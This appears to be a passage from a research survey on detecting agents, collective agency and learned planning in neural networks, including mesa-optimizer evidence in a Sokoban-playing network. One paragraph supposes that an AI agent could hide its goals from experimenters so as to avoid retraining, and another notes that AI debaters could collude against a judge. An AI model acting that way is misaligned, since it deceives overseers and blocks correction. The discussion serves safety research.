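Ten directed searches produced 1,600 combinations of rule and starting pattern. Of these, 486 gave moving patterns, and 261 of those passed the test. When Hamon and colleagues tried 117,000 combinations at random, which took as many simulations as the ten searches, they found only 30 moving patterns, of which 20 passed. The random search therefore had a higher pass rate, at two thirds compared with 54%. The main advantage of the directed searches was that they found far more moving patterns, and these also travelled faster among obstacles.

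The ten best patterns almost always survived on grids with up to 48 obstacles. They also survived when cells updated at different times, which had never happened during the search. Fast-moving obstacles and large amounts of noise often destroyed them.

This is good evidence that the patterns maintain themselves, but weaker evidence that they are directed toward a destination. A pattern counts as surviving whether it resumed its course after hitting an obstacle or bounced off and drifted away. Only the search program had a target position. If obstacles had pulled patterns in instead of blocking them, the search would probably have found a different rule, but existing patterns would have kept following the old one.

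### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a profit-maximizing firm would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

To turn this into an experiment, they distinguish two kinds of variable. An object-level variable describes what happens on a particular occasion. For the mouse on ice, the object-level variables are which way the mouse chooses to go, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. A mechanism variable describes how an object-level variable depends on what influences it. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for the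 mouse's choice is its policy.

If the mouse goes through the same trial many times, moving it to the left square in one trial is an object-level intervention, like knocking a torpedo off course. Making the floor more slippery in every trial is a mechanism intervention, and the mouse can learn from experience that its choices now have different effects.

The first row of the table shows the original set-up, in which the mouse should go right. Changing either probability can reverse the best choice:

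| Chance of reaching the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse goes right | Success if it goes left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the mouse usually slips to the side opposite the one it chooses, a mouse seeking the cheese should head away from it. A mouse that habitually goes right will still go right when the cheese moves. The test works even though the mouse makes only one choice between two actions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the comparison in *Agents and Devices* provides little evidence in such a case, because any description of the behaviour is already very short.

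### Finding the decision and the goal

A mouse that wants cheese will respond to changes in both the ice and the location of the cheese. The experimenter cuts some of the links between the things the mouse affects to find out which of them it wants for their own sake.

Suppose she starts handing out the cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse no longer has any reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If it had wanted to be in the right-hand square for some other reason, it would still respond.

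She also needs to check that the mouse responds because of the consequences of its choices. She can carry it to a random square regardless of what it chooses, and then change where the cheese usually is. A mouse that was choosing in order to get cheese now has no reason to change its policy, because its choices no longer affect where it ends up. The ball in the bowl fails this check because tilting the bowl would change where the ball goes even if the ball's position had no effect on anything else.

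Kenton and colleagues call an influence of one mechanism on another a "terminal edge" if it passes both checks. In the mouse example, a terminal edge runs from the mechanism for getting the cheese to the mouse's policy, because the policy responds to that mechanism even if getting the cheese affects nothing further, and stops responding if the mouse's choice has no effects. A terminal edge starts at the mechanism of a utility, which is something the agent wants for its own sake, and ends at the mechanism of a decision.

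The procedure has three algorithms. Algorithm 1 checks, for each pair of variables, whether changing one affects the other when all the rest are held fixed. It then cuts links to find the terminal edges. Algorithm 2 uses these edges to identify decisions and utilities, and assigns them to the same agent if terminal edges connect them. The result is a game graph, a diagram of the agents, their decisions and their utilities. Algorithm 3 works in reverse, deriving the influences between mechanisms from a game graph. A designer could use it to work out which changes in the world a planned system would adapt to.

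### The assumptions behind the theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 1 and 2 produce the correct game graph if five assumptions hold:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions can affect its utilities, and no chain of such effects joins it to another agent's decisions or utilities.
2. After any mechanism intervention, every agent adopts the best policy for its own utility in every situation, given what the other agents do.
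3. If several policies are equally good, an agent always chooses between them in the same order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges leading into them.
5. The experimenter can make each variable depend in any way she likes on the variables that directly influence it.

Under these assumptions, the algorithms find every decision and utility, assign each to the right agent, and report no false ones. If some of the assumptions fail, Algorithm 2 may still find a decision, as long as the experimenter includes something the agent cares about and can make relevant changes that the agent can respond to. But it may also report decisions that do not exist.

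The theorem is less useful for detecting agents than it sounds. Its assumption about terminal edges comes close to assuming that the definition of an agent is correct, and its assumption about best policies excludes agents that adapt slowly or resist changing their habits. For example, a week-long experiment would fail to identify a mouse as an agent if the mouse needed a month to change its habits.

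Kenton and colleagues also show that if a human and a robot share the same utility, Algorithm 2 assigns all their decisions to one agent. They regard this as an error, though it might be useful to someone who wants to know whether a group acts as one. The algorithm also fails to identify an agent whose choice directly affects only another agent's utility, even if the other agent's reaction then affects the first agent's utility.

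The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. If the experimenter includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, she finds that the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If she leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out the correctness of the readings, the designer appears to want a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake. Similarly, an investigator who left out profit might conclude that a firm valued market share for its own sake.

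### Thermostats and frozen policies

If somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore say the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

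Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, counting the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and training adjusts its policy to earn more reward. Engineers often freeze the policy when training ends. If its actions later start to have different effects, the policy stays the same, though retraining would produce a new one.

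This verdict shouldn't be reassuring, because it shows only that the system's behaviour will not adapt if the effects of its actions change. As long as the world works as it did in training, a frozen policy can pursue a goal as effectively as one that is still learning. For example, a frozen chess program still beats people, and assuming that it wants to win still predicts its moves.

Including the creation process can also make the definition very broad. A bottle cap and its designers together count as an agent, which seems fair, because the designers have goals. But sunflowers and natural selection together would also seem to count, because if sunlight had harmed sunflowers, selection would have favoured plants that turned away from it, even though selection does not anticipate anything. Kenton and colleagues accept that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever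 created them.

Their phrase "in general" matters for more capable systems, because some frozen networks can adapt without further training. If someone tells a language model that a command for deleting files now only hides them, the model can choose a different command, much as a person would. This can count as adapting even though the same fixed network is responding to a new message, because a person who hears the news and acts on it could also be described as following an unchanged policy.

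Experimenters can test a frozen model by changing its environment. If the program that learned to find doors in mazes plans its own routes, it should cope with a change it can see, such as a switch that reverses its controls, even if training never included anything similar, whereas a program that has only memorized what to do probably will not. The experiment can provide evidence of a mesa-optimizer, but only if the model has a way to find out what has changed.

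### Running the experiment

Kenton and colleagues apply their algorithms to diagrams, not to running systems. They suggest that people could carry out the interventions on real systems or as thought experiments, and that experiments will be easiest in software simulations, where changing a mechanism takes little effort.

The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. The mouse example has three object-level variables and three mechanisms, which gives 30 ordered pairs to test, each under many settings of the other four variables. With 20 object-level variables and their mechanisms, there would be 1,560 pairs. Kenton and colleagues mention that more efficient methods exist. But if the system learns only during training, each change to a mechanism could require a new training run, which in practice only the developer can do. An outsider with access to the finished model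 can test only how well it adapts without retraining.

Researchers cannot run the full procedure on a market because they cannot hold everything else fixed. A new tax changes what a firm earns at each price, and firms notice it, but wages, fashions and competitors' plans may change in the same month. Researchers have more control over pricing programs in a simulation, where they can force one program to cut its price and watch how its rivals respond. But this is an object-level intervention, which does not change how prices affect outcomes.

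The most basic difficulty is that a system can't adapt to a change it hasn't detected. A shopkeeper who cares only about profit will keep the old price if he hasn't noticed that his customers have become more sensitive to price. An experimenter would see the same behavior from a shopkeeper with no interest in profit. She therefore needs separate evidence that the system has registered the change, such as a revised sales forecast, before treating a lack of response as evidence against a goal. She also has to wait until the system has finished learning. Kenton and colleagues note that complete precision would require an infinite number of trials.

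A system might also recognise the experiment and hide its goals. Suppose an AI agent expects its developers to retrain it if they discover what it wants. Its best policy may then be to show no response, so that it appears not to be an agent. The assumptions behind the theorem exclude agents that plan around how others will react to their policies, and Kenton and colleagues leave open which systems might learn to do so.

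## Tests of whether a group acts as one agent

Most tests for goals assume that someone has already decided where the system's boundary lies and can list its inputs and outputs. The boundary is obvious when an experimenter wants to knock a torpedo off course, but finding it may be the hardest part of testing a group. For example, a team of AI agents that writes software might or might not include the program that assigns the tasks, or the engineer who reads the reports.

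Drawing the boundary in the wrong place can hide a goal. Suppose a company sells printers at a loss and makes the money back on ink. An observer who looks only at the printer division would conclude that it is either bad at making money or not trying to. The low prices make sense once she includes the ink division. The right boundary can also depend on the activity. Abel and colleagues repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.

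Trying every boundary is impractical. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2 ways to divide *n* variables into a system and its environment. For 20 agents with one variable each, that is more than a million.

### Groups that predict their own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, look for the boundaries of individuals without relying on skins or cell walls. They imagine visitors to another planet trying to identify its individuals while knowing almost nothing about life there. They propose that an individual is a collection of things that carries information from its own past into its future.

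They measure this with mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and an honest report of the result removes all of it, so the toss and the report share 1 bit. If *S* is the present state of a candidate group, *S*′ its next state and *E* the present state of its environment, Krakauer and colleagues define three quantities:

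- organismal individuality, *I*(*S*′; *S*), is how much the group's present state reveals about its next one;
- colonial individuality, *I*(*S*′; *S* | *E*), is how much the group's present state reveals to somebody who already knows the state of the environment;
- environmental determination, *I*(*S*′; *E* | *S*), is how much the environment reveals to somebody who already knows the state of the group.

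For example, suppose a group is either busy or idle each day and its surroundings are either wet or dry, with both equally likely at the start.

| What determines whether the group is busy tomorrow | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether it is busy today | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether today is wet, in changeable weather | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether today is wet, in a place that is always wet or always dry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
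| Both: it changes state after a wet day, in changeable weather | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, neither the group nor the weather predicts anything alone, but together they predict tomorrow perfectly. This kind of information is called synergy, and researchers have also measured it among language models.

The third row is more troubling. Krakauer and colleagues simulated two interacting units and found a similar pattern when the environment had a memory, with organismal individuality high and the other two quantities low. They interpret this as a system that has adapted to its environment and now carries information about it. However, a puddle carries information about whether a place is wet but has not adapted to anything. A stone painted either black or white would match the first row, because its colour today predicts its colour tomorrow. These measures may find things that persist, but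 they do not show that those things have goals.

To find a boundary, an observer can start with a small system and add variables, checking each time whether the larger system better predicts its own future. In a 2014 version of the paper, Krakauer and colleagues suggest that adding a person's metabolism to a description of their movements would help, but adding somebody else's limbs probably would not. However, both measures of individuality never fall as the system grows, so the whole world always scores at least as well as any part of it. They acknowledge that finding a precise boundary would require a penalty for size, but do not propose a particular one.

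*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to groups of species in a model ecosystem. A group counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse. This test needs a score that can fall as the group grows, which rules out raw mutual information.

Two copies of one program may behave alike because they run the same code, even if neither has ever affected the other. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that the information in two exact copies cannot distinguish them, and uses interventions to separate them. If changing one copy has no effect on the other, their similarity is not evidence that they form a group.

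### Markov blankets

Another way to find boundaries from data is to look for Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced to aid statistical inference. A set of variables is a system's Markov blanket if an observer who knows their values can learn nothing more about the inside of the system from the outside. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives the example of a bacterium, whose blanket consists of its membrane and the protein filaments beneath it.

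The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets central to the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how living things maintain themselves. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues argue in *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) that every living system has a Markov blanket, and that systems with blankets can assemble into a larger system with its own blanket. If so, an observer might detect a collective by finding its blanket.

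*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that takes recordings of many small elements and labels each element as part of an object's interior, its boundary or its environment. It favours labels that make the behaviour of the whole simple to describe. The labels can change over time, which would be useful for a group whose members come and go. The algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a simulated cell and those of a burning fuse, where the flame keeps moving to new material.

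However, a burning fuse has a blanket but no goal, and a blanket can surround things that do not belong together. Suppose the traders in a market learn about the world only from the price and affect it only through their orders. Then the price and the orders of all the traders whose surnames begin with M form a blanket around those traders' thoughts. The same is true of any other set of traders. Beck and Ramstead accept that a blanket shows only one possible way of dividing a system in two.

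Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021) that researchers have confused two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a statistical model, whereas a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. Inferring a physical boundary from a Pearl blanket in the same place requires further premises, and they argue that the conclusion then rests mainly on those premises rather than on the mathematics. The example of the traders supports them, since the blanket around the M's depends only on how traders communicate.

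In reply, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) argues for a continuum between the two interpretations instead of a sharp distinction. Another commentary, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), argues that the loose definition of Friston blankets obscures the difference between observing a system and intervening in it. That difference matters for groups because two members can move together for years without either responding to the other.

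### Replacing a group with one decision-maker

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based on interventions. A group counts as a collective agent if a simpler model, which replaces the group with one rational decision-maker, correctly predicts how the group responds when someone changes its circumstances. The members need not have a leader or share a goal, although many philosophers would require them to share intentions. The paper mentions insects and the flowers they pollinate as a possible example.

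The test relies on causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal model is faithful to a detailed one. Suppose a room has two electric heaters. A detailed model has a variable for the power of each heater, and a simple model has only their total power. One translation converts values, so that heater powers of 400 and 600 watts become a total of 1,000 watts. Another converts interventions, so that turning the first heater up by 200 watts becomes raising the total by 200 watts. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if applying an intervention to the detailed model and translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the simple model.

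If one heater stands beside an open window, the calculations give different results. A total of 1,000 watts warms the room less when more of it comes from that heater, so no model based only on total wattage can correctly predict how much the room warms.

Jørgensen and colleagues extend this to models with agents, where interventions include changes to how actions lead to outcomes, called mechanism interventions. The decision-maker in the simple model must choose the best policy for its utility function after every such change. Any policy would meet this requirement if the utility function were constant, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs in at least two situations.

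### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic programs, a common design in reinforcement learning, are a small example of a collective agent. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's utility depends on how accurate its predictions are, and the actor's depends on how much reward the critic predicts for the chosen action. The program as a whole seems to pursue reward, although neither part has reward as its own utility. An established method for reading incentives off a causal diagram even suggests that neither part has any incentive to influence the world.

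Suppose a robot can push or pull a door. Pushing opens it 90% of the time and pulling 20% of the time. The robot receives a reward with probability 0.6 if the door is open and 0.1 if it is shut. An accurate critic predicts 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 for pushing and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 for pulling, so the actor pushes.

An experimenter then swaps the two reward probabilities, so that a shut door is better. Once the critic has learned this, it predicts 0.15 for pushing and 0.50 for pulling, and the actor pulls. A single agent that wanted reward would have made the same choices as the actor, both before and after the swap. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for all values of these probabilities, so a model with one reward-maximizing agent and no critic is a valid abstraction of the program. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested such a model but gave no argument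 for it.

The match depends on the critic relearning after each change. If engineers froze the critic after the first round of training, the actor would keep pushing the door after the swap. The simple model also leaves out the critic, so it cannot predict the effect of tampering with the critic's predictions.

### Shared goals and fixed policies

Members with the same goal may not form a collective agent. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, both receive 1 if they both choose 0, and neither receives anything if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both, so the one-agent model fails even though the two agents want the same thing. The model would succeed if each agent chose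 on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice.

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm gives a different result, since it treats decisions that serve the same utility as belonging to one agent. The stricter test seems better for detecting groups, because a group's power comes from its ability to coordinate, and these two agents cannot reliably coordinate.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a theorem that rules out collective agency in some groups. A group is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

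1. No member whose actions make up the group's decision ever changes its policy in response to changes elsewhere.
2. The one-agent model is a valid abstraction, and every intervention in it corresponds to some intervention on the actual members.
3. The one-agent model keeps all the information that feeds directly into the decision, so it never treats two different inputs as the same.

The third condition prevents a change in the mix of requests from being mistaken for a change in the group's policy. Suppose a group of programs always approves requests from Paris and always rejects requests from Rome, but the simple model records only that a request came from Europe. If most requests come from Paris one month and from Rome the next, the group will seem to have changed its policy on European requests, although no program has changed.

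The theorem might help people who use AI systems to check other AI systems. In a debate, for instance, two systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, and the arrangement fails if they collude. But, as with frozen policies, a group that fails the test may still be harmful, because a designer or a training process may already have fitted its members' policies to a common goal. The theorem also does not show that members who do adapt will form a collective agent.

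### Countries as agents

Few groups will match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely some simulated groups came to it. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the total for all five. The first two terms mean that citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, and the last that everybody's pollution harms them. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen.

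An intervention lowers *a* by a different amount for each citizen, as a tax or a campaign against pollution might. In the detailed model, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The simpler model replaces each country with one agent whose utility function has the same form as a citizen's. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the five countries' preferences. They then tested the predictions on 500 new interventions.

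They compared three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens, and payments give citizens an incentive to report honestly. Under median voting, the country chooses the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

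A country with three citizens shows how the rules differ. Ignoring the harm from total pollution, the citizens' utilities are 4*q* − *q*², 6*q* − *q*² and 8*q* − *q*², so they prefer levels of 2, 3 and 4. A campaign then persuades the third citizen to prefer 3.4.

| Voting rule | Pollution before | Pollution after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VCG | 3 | 2.8 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Random dictator | 2, 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 3.4 |

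Under VCG voting, the country behaves exactly like one agent whose utility function is the sum of the three utility functions, 18*q* − 3*q*². After the campaign, the sum is 16.8*q* − 3*q*². The sum of citizens' utilities always has the same form, so the one-agent model is exact for this rule.

Jørgensen and colleagues added up the average errors for the five countries and compared them with a baseline that ignores the intervention and always predicts the original level of pollution:

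| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with one agent per country | Reduction in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

Under VCG voting, the countries are agents of the assumed kind, so the remaining 5% error must come from the network's imperfect translation. Median voting is harder to model because the country acts on the wishes of its middle citizen, and an intervention can change who that is. With about 100 citizens or more in each country, the new middle citizen is probably similar to the old one, which would explain why the error is still small.

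Under a random dictator, the same intervention has different outcomes depending on who wins the lottery. The interventions lower *a* by at most 0.1, but *a* varies between 0.35 and 0.65 among citizens, so the choice of dictator often matters more than the intervention. On any one occasion the country still acts like a perfectly rational agent, because its dictator is one, but that agent changes from one lottery to the next. The network could have matched the baseline by ignoring the interventions, so it probably scored below zero because it learned chance patterns in the lottery results. The negative score does not indicate less agency than a score of zero would.

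The baseline, a prediction of no change, is also easy to beat. Any model that had learned that people who want less pollution vote for less of it would do better. A fairer baseline would be a network that predicted pollution directly from the interventions, without treating countries as agents. Jørgensen and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so the 95.0% does not show how much of the improvement comes from treating countries as agents.

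### What a real group would not grant

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism. They describe VCG voting itself as unrealistic. Every simulated citizen has a utility function of the same known form and responds perfectly to everybody else. Real people make mistakes and make deals, which can lead to outcomes that no individual would have reached alone.

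The simulation also assumes that each group settles into an equilibrium before anyone measures it. Groups of learning programs can instead cycle, with each program adapting to what the others did last, and Jørgensen and colleagues note that equilibrium models do not capture this. A market might never settle either, because traders enter and leave while others are still adjusting, and it combines their orders in a more complicated way than a vote does.

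Another obstacle is that the network needed 1,000 interventions for training, each with a known change to every citizen's preferences. Nobody could do that to a real country. Developers could come closer with a group of AI agents, since they can rewrite each agent's instructions and restart the group, but they could not be sure that the new instructions had changed each agent's preferences as intended.

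Finally, the simulation does not solve the boundary problem, because Jørgensen and colleagues decided in advance which citizens belonged to which country. An investigator with only a list of 1,000 people could try different groupings and keep the one whose one-agent models predicted best, but there are far too many to try them all. She would need other evidence to suggest candidates, such as records of who communicates with whom.

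## Looking for learned search inside game-playing networks

A researcher can record everything that happens inside a neural network while it runs, which nobody can do for a country. She can also change any of the numbers inside the network and run it again from the same starting point. The difficulty is working out what the numbers mean.

Game-playing networks offer a good way to test Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that training could produce a search process that no programmer had built. In model-free reinforcement learning, the designers supply neither a planning procedure nor a simulator for trying out moves, so any planner researchers find inside the network must have come from training. Observers also have no reason to imagine a person at work in such a network, because it produces no words and its internal activity consists of grids of numbers. Strong play alone is weak evidence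 of search, because Block's table of stored replies could play just as well.

### What each method can prove

Researchers use probes, which are small classifiers, to find out what information a network contains. For example, they record the network's activity at the start of a game, note where a piece went 30 moves later, and train a probe to predict that location from the activity. If the probe succeeds on new games, the activity contained information about where the piece would go.

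However, the probe might have computed the answer itself. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes small and by training the same kind of probe on the raw position or on an untrained network for comparison. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also decodes all the steps of a plan at once, because a decoder that predicts them one at a time can use its earlier predictions to fill in later steps, producing a plan that the network never had.

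A network may also contain information that it does not use. A car's odometer predicts how worn the tyres are, but winding it back does not restore them. To test whether the network uses the information a probe reads, researchers change the activity that carries it and check whether the behaviour changes to match. A crude change can alter behaviour just by damaging the network, so they compare the results with those of random changes of the same size. A successful intervention shows that the network uses a plan, but the plan could have been memorised rather than found by search.

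Finally, researchers can test whether a network improves when given more time on the same position. A table of stored answers would not. A network that improves must be working out its answer gradually, though it could do so by refining a single plan without comparing it to others.

### A network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one hasty push can make the level impossible.

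Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC on levels with four boxes. Its internal state is a stack of grids that match the board square by square. Before each move, it runs three layers of processing three times, and it carries its state forward to the next move. The network can therefore compute step by step, but its design doesn't specify what it should compute.

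After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels. A network designed to simulate possible futures solved 84%, and one built around a search tree solved 57%. DRC's performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes. But an ordinary network with no memory from one move to the next solved 96% of the four-box levels, so a high score is only weak evidence of planning.

Giving DRC extra time produced better evidence of planning. Guez and colleagues made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels, and DRC then solved about 5% more of them. A simpler network with memory but no grids did not improve. The researchers judged planning by behaviour, and asked what one should say about a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Behaviour is not enough to identify a mesa-optimizer under the strict definition, which concerns the algorithm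 inside the network.

### Time to think

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of DRC and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six extra thinking steps. The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the network could solve only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. This could block the other boxes.

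The player sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box. Each step costs 0.1 points of reward, so this looks like a mistake, and a score computed from the moves alone would probably count it as one. Most of the 13,702 recorded circles began within the first five steps of a level. Making the player stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. Replacing a circle with the same number of thinking steps left the player's next 30 moves unchanged in at least 60% of levels.

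The walking therefore seems to give the network time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by training new copies that were allowed to stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. These copies replaced some of their walking with standing still. Some circles may be accidents, but most seem to serve a purpose that nobody could have seen from the moves.

### Reading and changing the plan

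*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning: the network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

They began by training two kinds of probe. For each square, one predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the other predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either probe can also predict that this will never happen. The main version of each probe uses only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square and has 160 adjustable settings, so it could hardly have learned to solve Sokoban itself. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing.

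The changing arrows suggested how the plans form. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and sometimes a longer route replaced one that ran into difficulty. During five steps of standing still, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the rest, because it consists mainly of examples that look like evaluation.

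To test whether the plans affect the network's behavior, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, leaving the network to fill in the rest of the long route. In the network's last layer, this made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random patterns of the same size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. In the first layer, the box intervention worked 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

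These were simple, hand-made levels. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on hard levels and needed a more precise intervention to see any effect. For four of their probes, they report how well each predicted the future and how often changing what it read changed the player's action as intended. The F1 score in the table penalizes both false predictions and missed ones, and 100 is perfect. The best case counts a success if any of the alternatives they tried worked, since some would have trapped a box.

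| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked (%) | Best case (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Changing the activity that the third probe reads had almost no effect, though a researcher relying on prediction alone might have concluded that the network decides which box to push next and stores the decision there. The box-direction probe, by contrast, predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, and when the researchers replaced the direction stored in the activity, the network often followed the new one.

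When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. This is the same kind of test as knocking a torpedo off course, except that it disturbs the plan instead of the position.

### How the network builds a plan

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network formed it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of that process through the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

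The network's state contains 96 grids, called channels, and they found that they could read many of them without a probe. In a "push right" channel, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. They classified 59 channels as path channels, which hold the routes of the boxes and the player. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to there being more path channels.

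A kernel is a small block of weights that the network applies at every square. Some kernels start a route at each box and each target, and others extend it forward from the box or backward from the target. Suppose a box is six squares to the left of a target with nothing in between. In an idealized version, the network first marks "push right" on the box's own square and on the square just before the target. The forward kernel then marks the next square along from the box, while the backward kernel marks the next square back from the target. One more round joins the two halves and completes the plan.

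Separate kernels turn corners. They are weaker than the straight ones, so a route turns mainly when it can no longer go straight on.

Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels, and the same kernels carry these back along the route that hit the wall. This makes the route fade and allows an alternative to grow, which amounts to backtracking. In one maze, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative numbers at a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route straight through it. Across 512 levels, this kind of edit stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold imminent ones.

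If two routes leave the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. Cutting the connections that cause this suppression left both routes active.

This account also made it possible to fix a failure. The network could not solve zigzag mazes of 16 by 16 squares or more because its routes faded before they were finished. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the routes by 1.2 let it solve mazes of up to 25 by 25. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels.

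Taufeeque and colleagues also used their direct reading of the channels to argue that the earlier probes relied partly on spurious correlates, which are channels whose activity accompanies a future move without helping to cause it. Their evidence is that interventions on the player's moves worked 20.7% of the time with the probe and 53.2% with the channels. For boxes, the rates were 82.5% and 86.3%, with overlapping margins of error, so the box probe may have been nearly right.

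### Has anyone found a mesa-optimizer?

In the same 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. The word "agentic" distinguishes such networks from those that may run a learning procedure, such as gradient descent, on examples in their input. They describe a mesa-optimizer as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The original definition is stricter because it requires an internal search for options that score high on an explicitly represented objective.

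The network comes close to meeting the first half. It generates partial routes, discards those that hit obstacles, and settles conflicts between the rest. In 2024, some of the same researchers had reported, with low confidence, that it did not search in this sense. They had looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, and the benefit of thinking time did not depend on how many positions a standard search program would have to examine. The 2025 paper proposes that the strength of activity in the path channels is itself the value, because targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network follows the strongest one.

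Training penalizes every step, so a network that had stored the training objective should rank a short route above a long one. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes lacked their last two squares, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter lacked two, it chose the shorter one. The network ordinarily prefers short routes only because it finishes them first.

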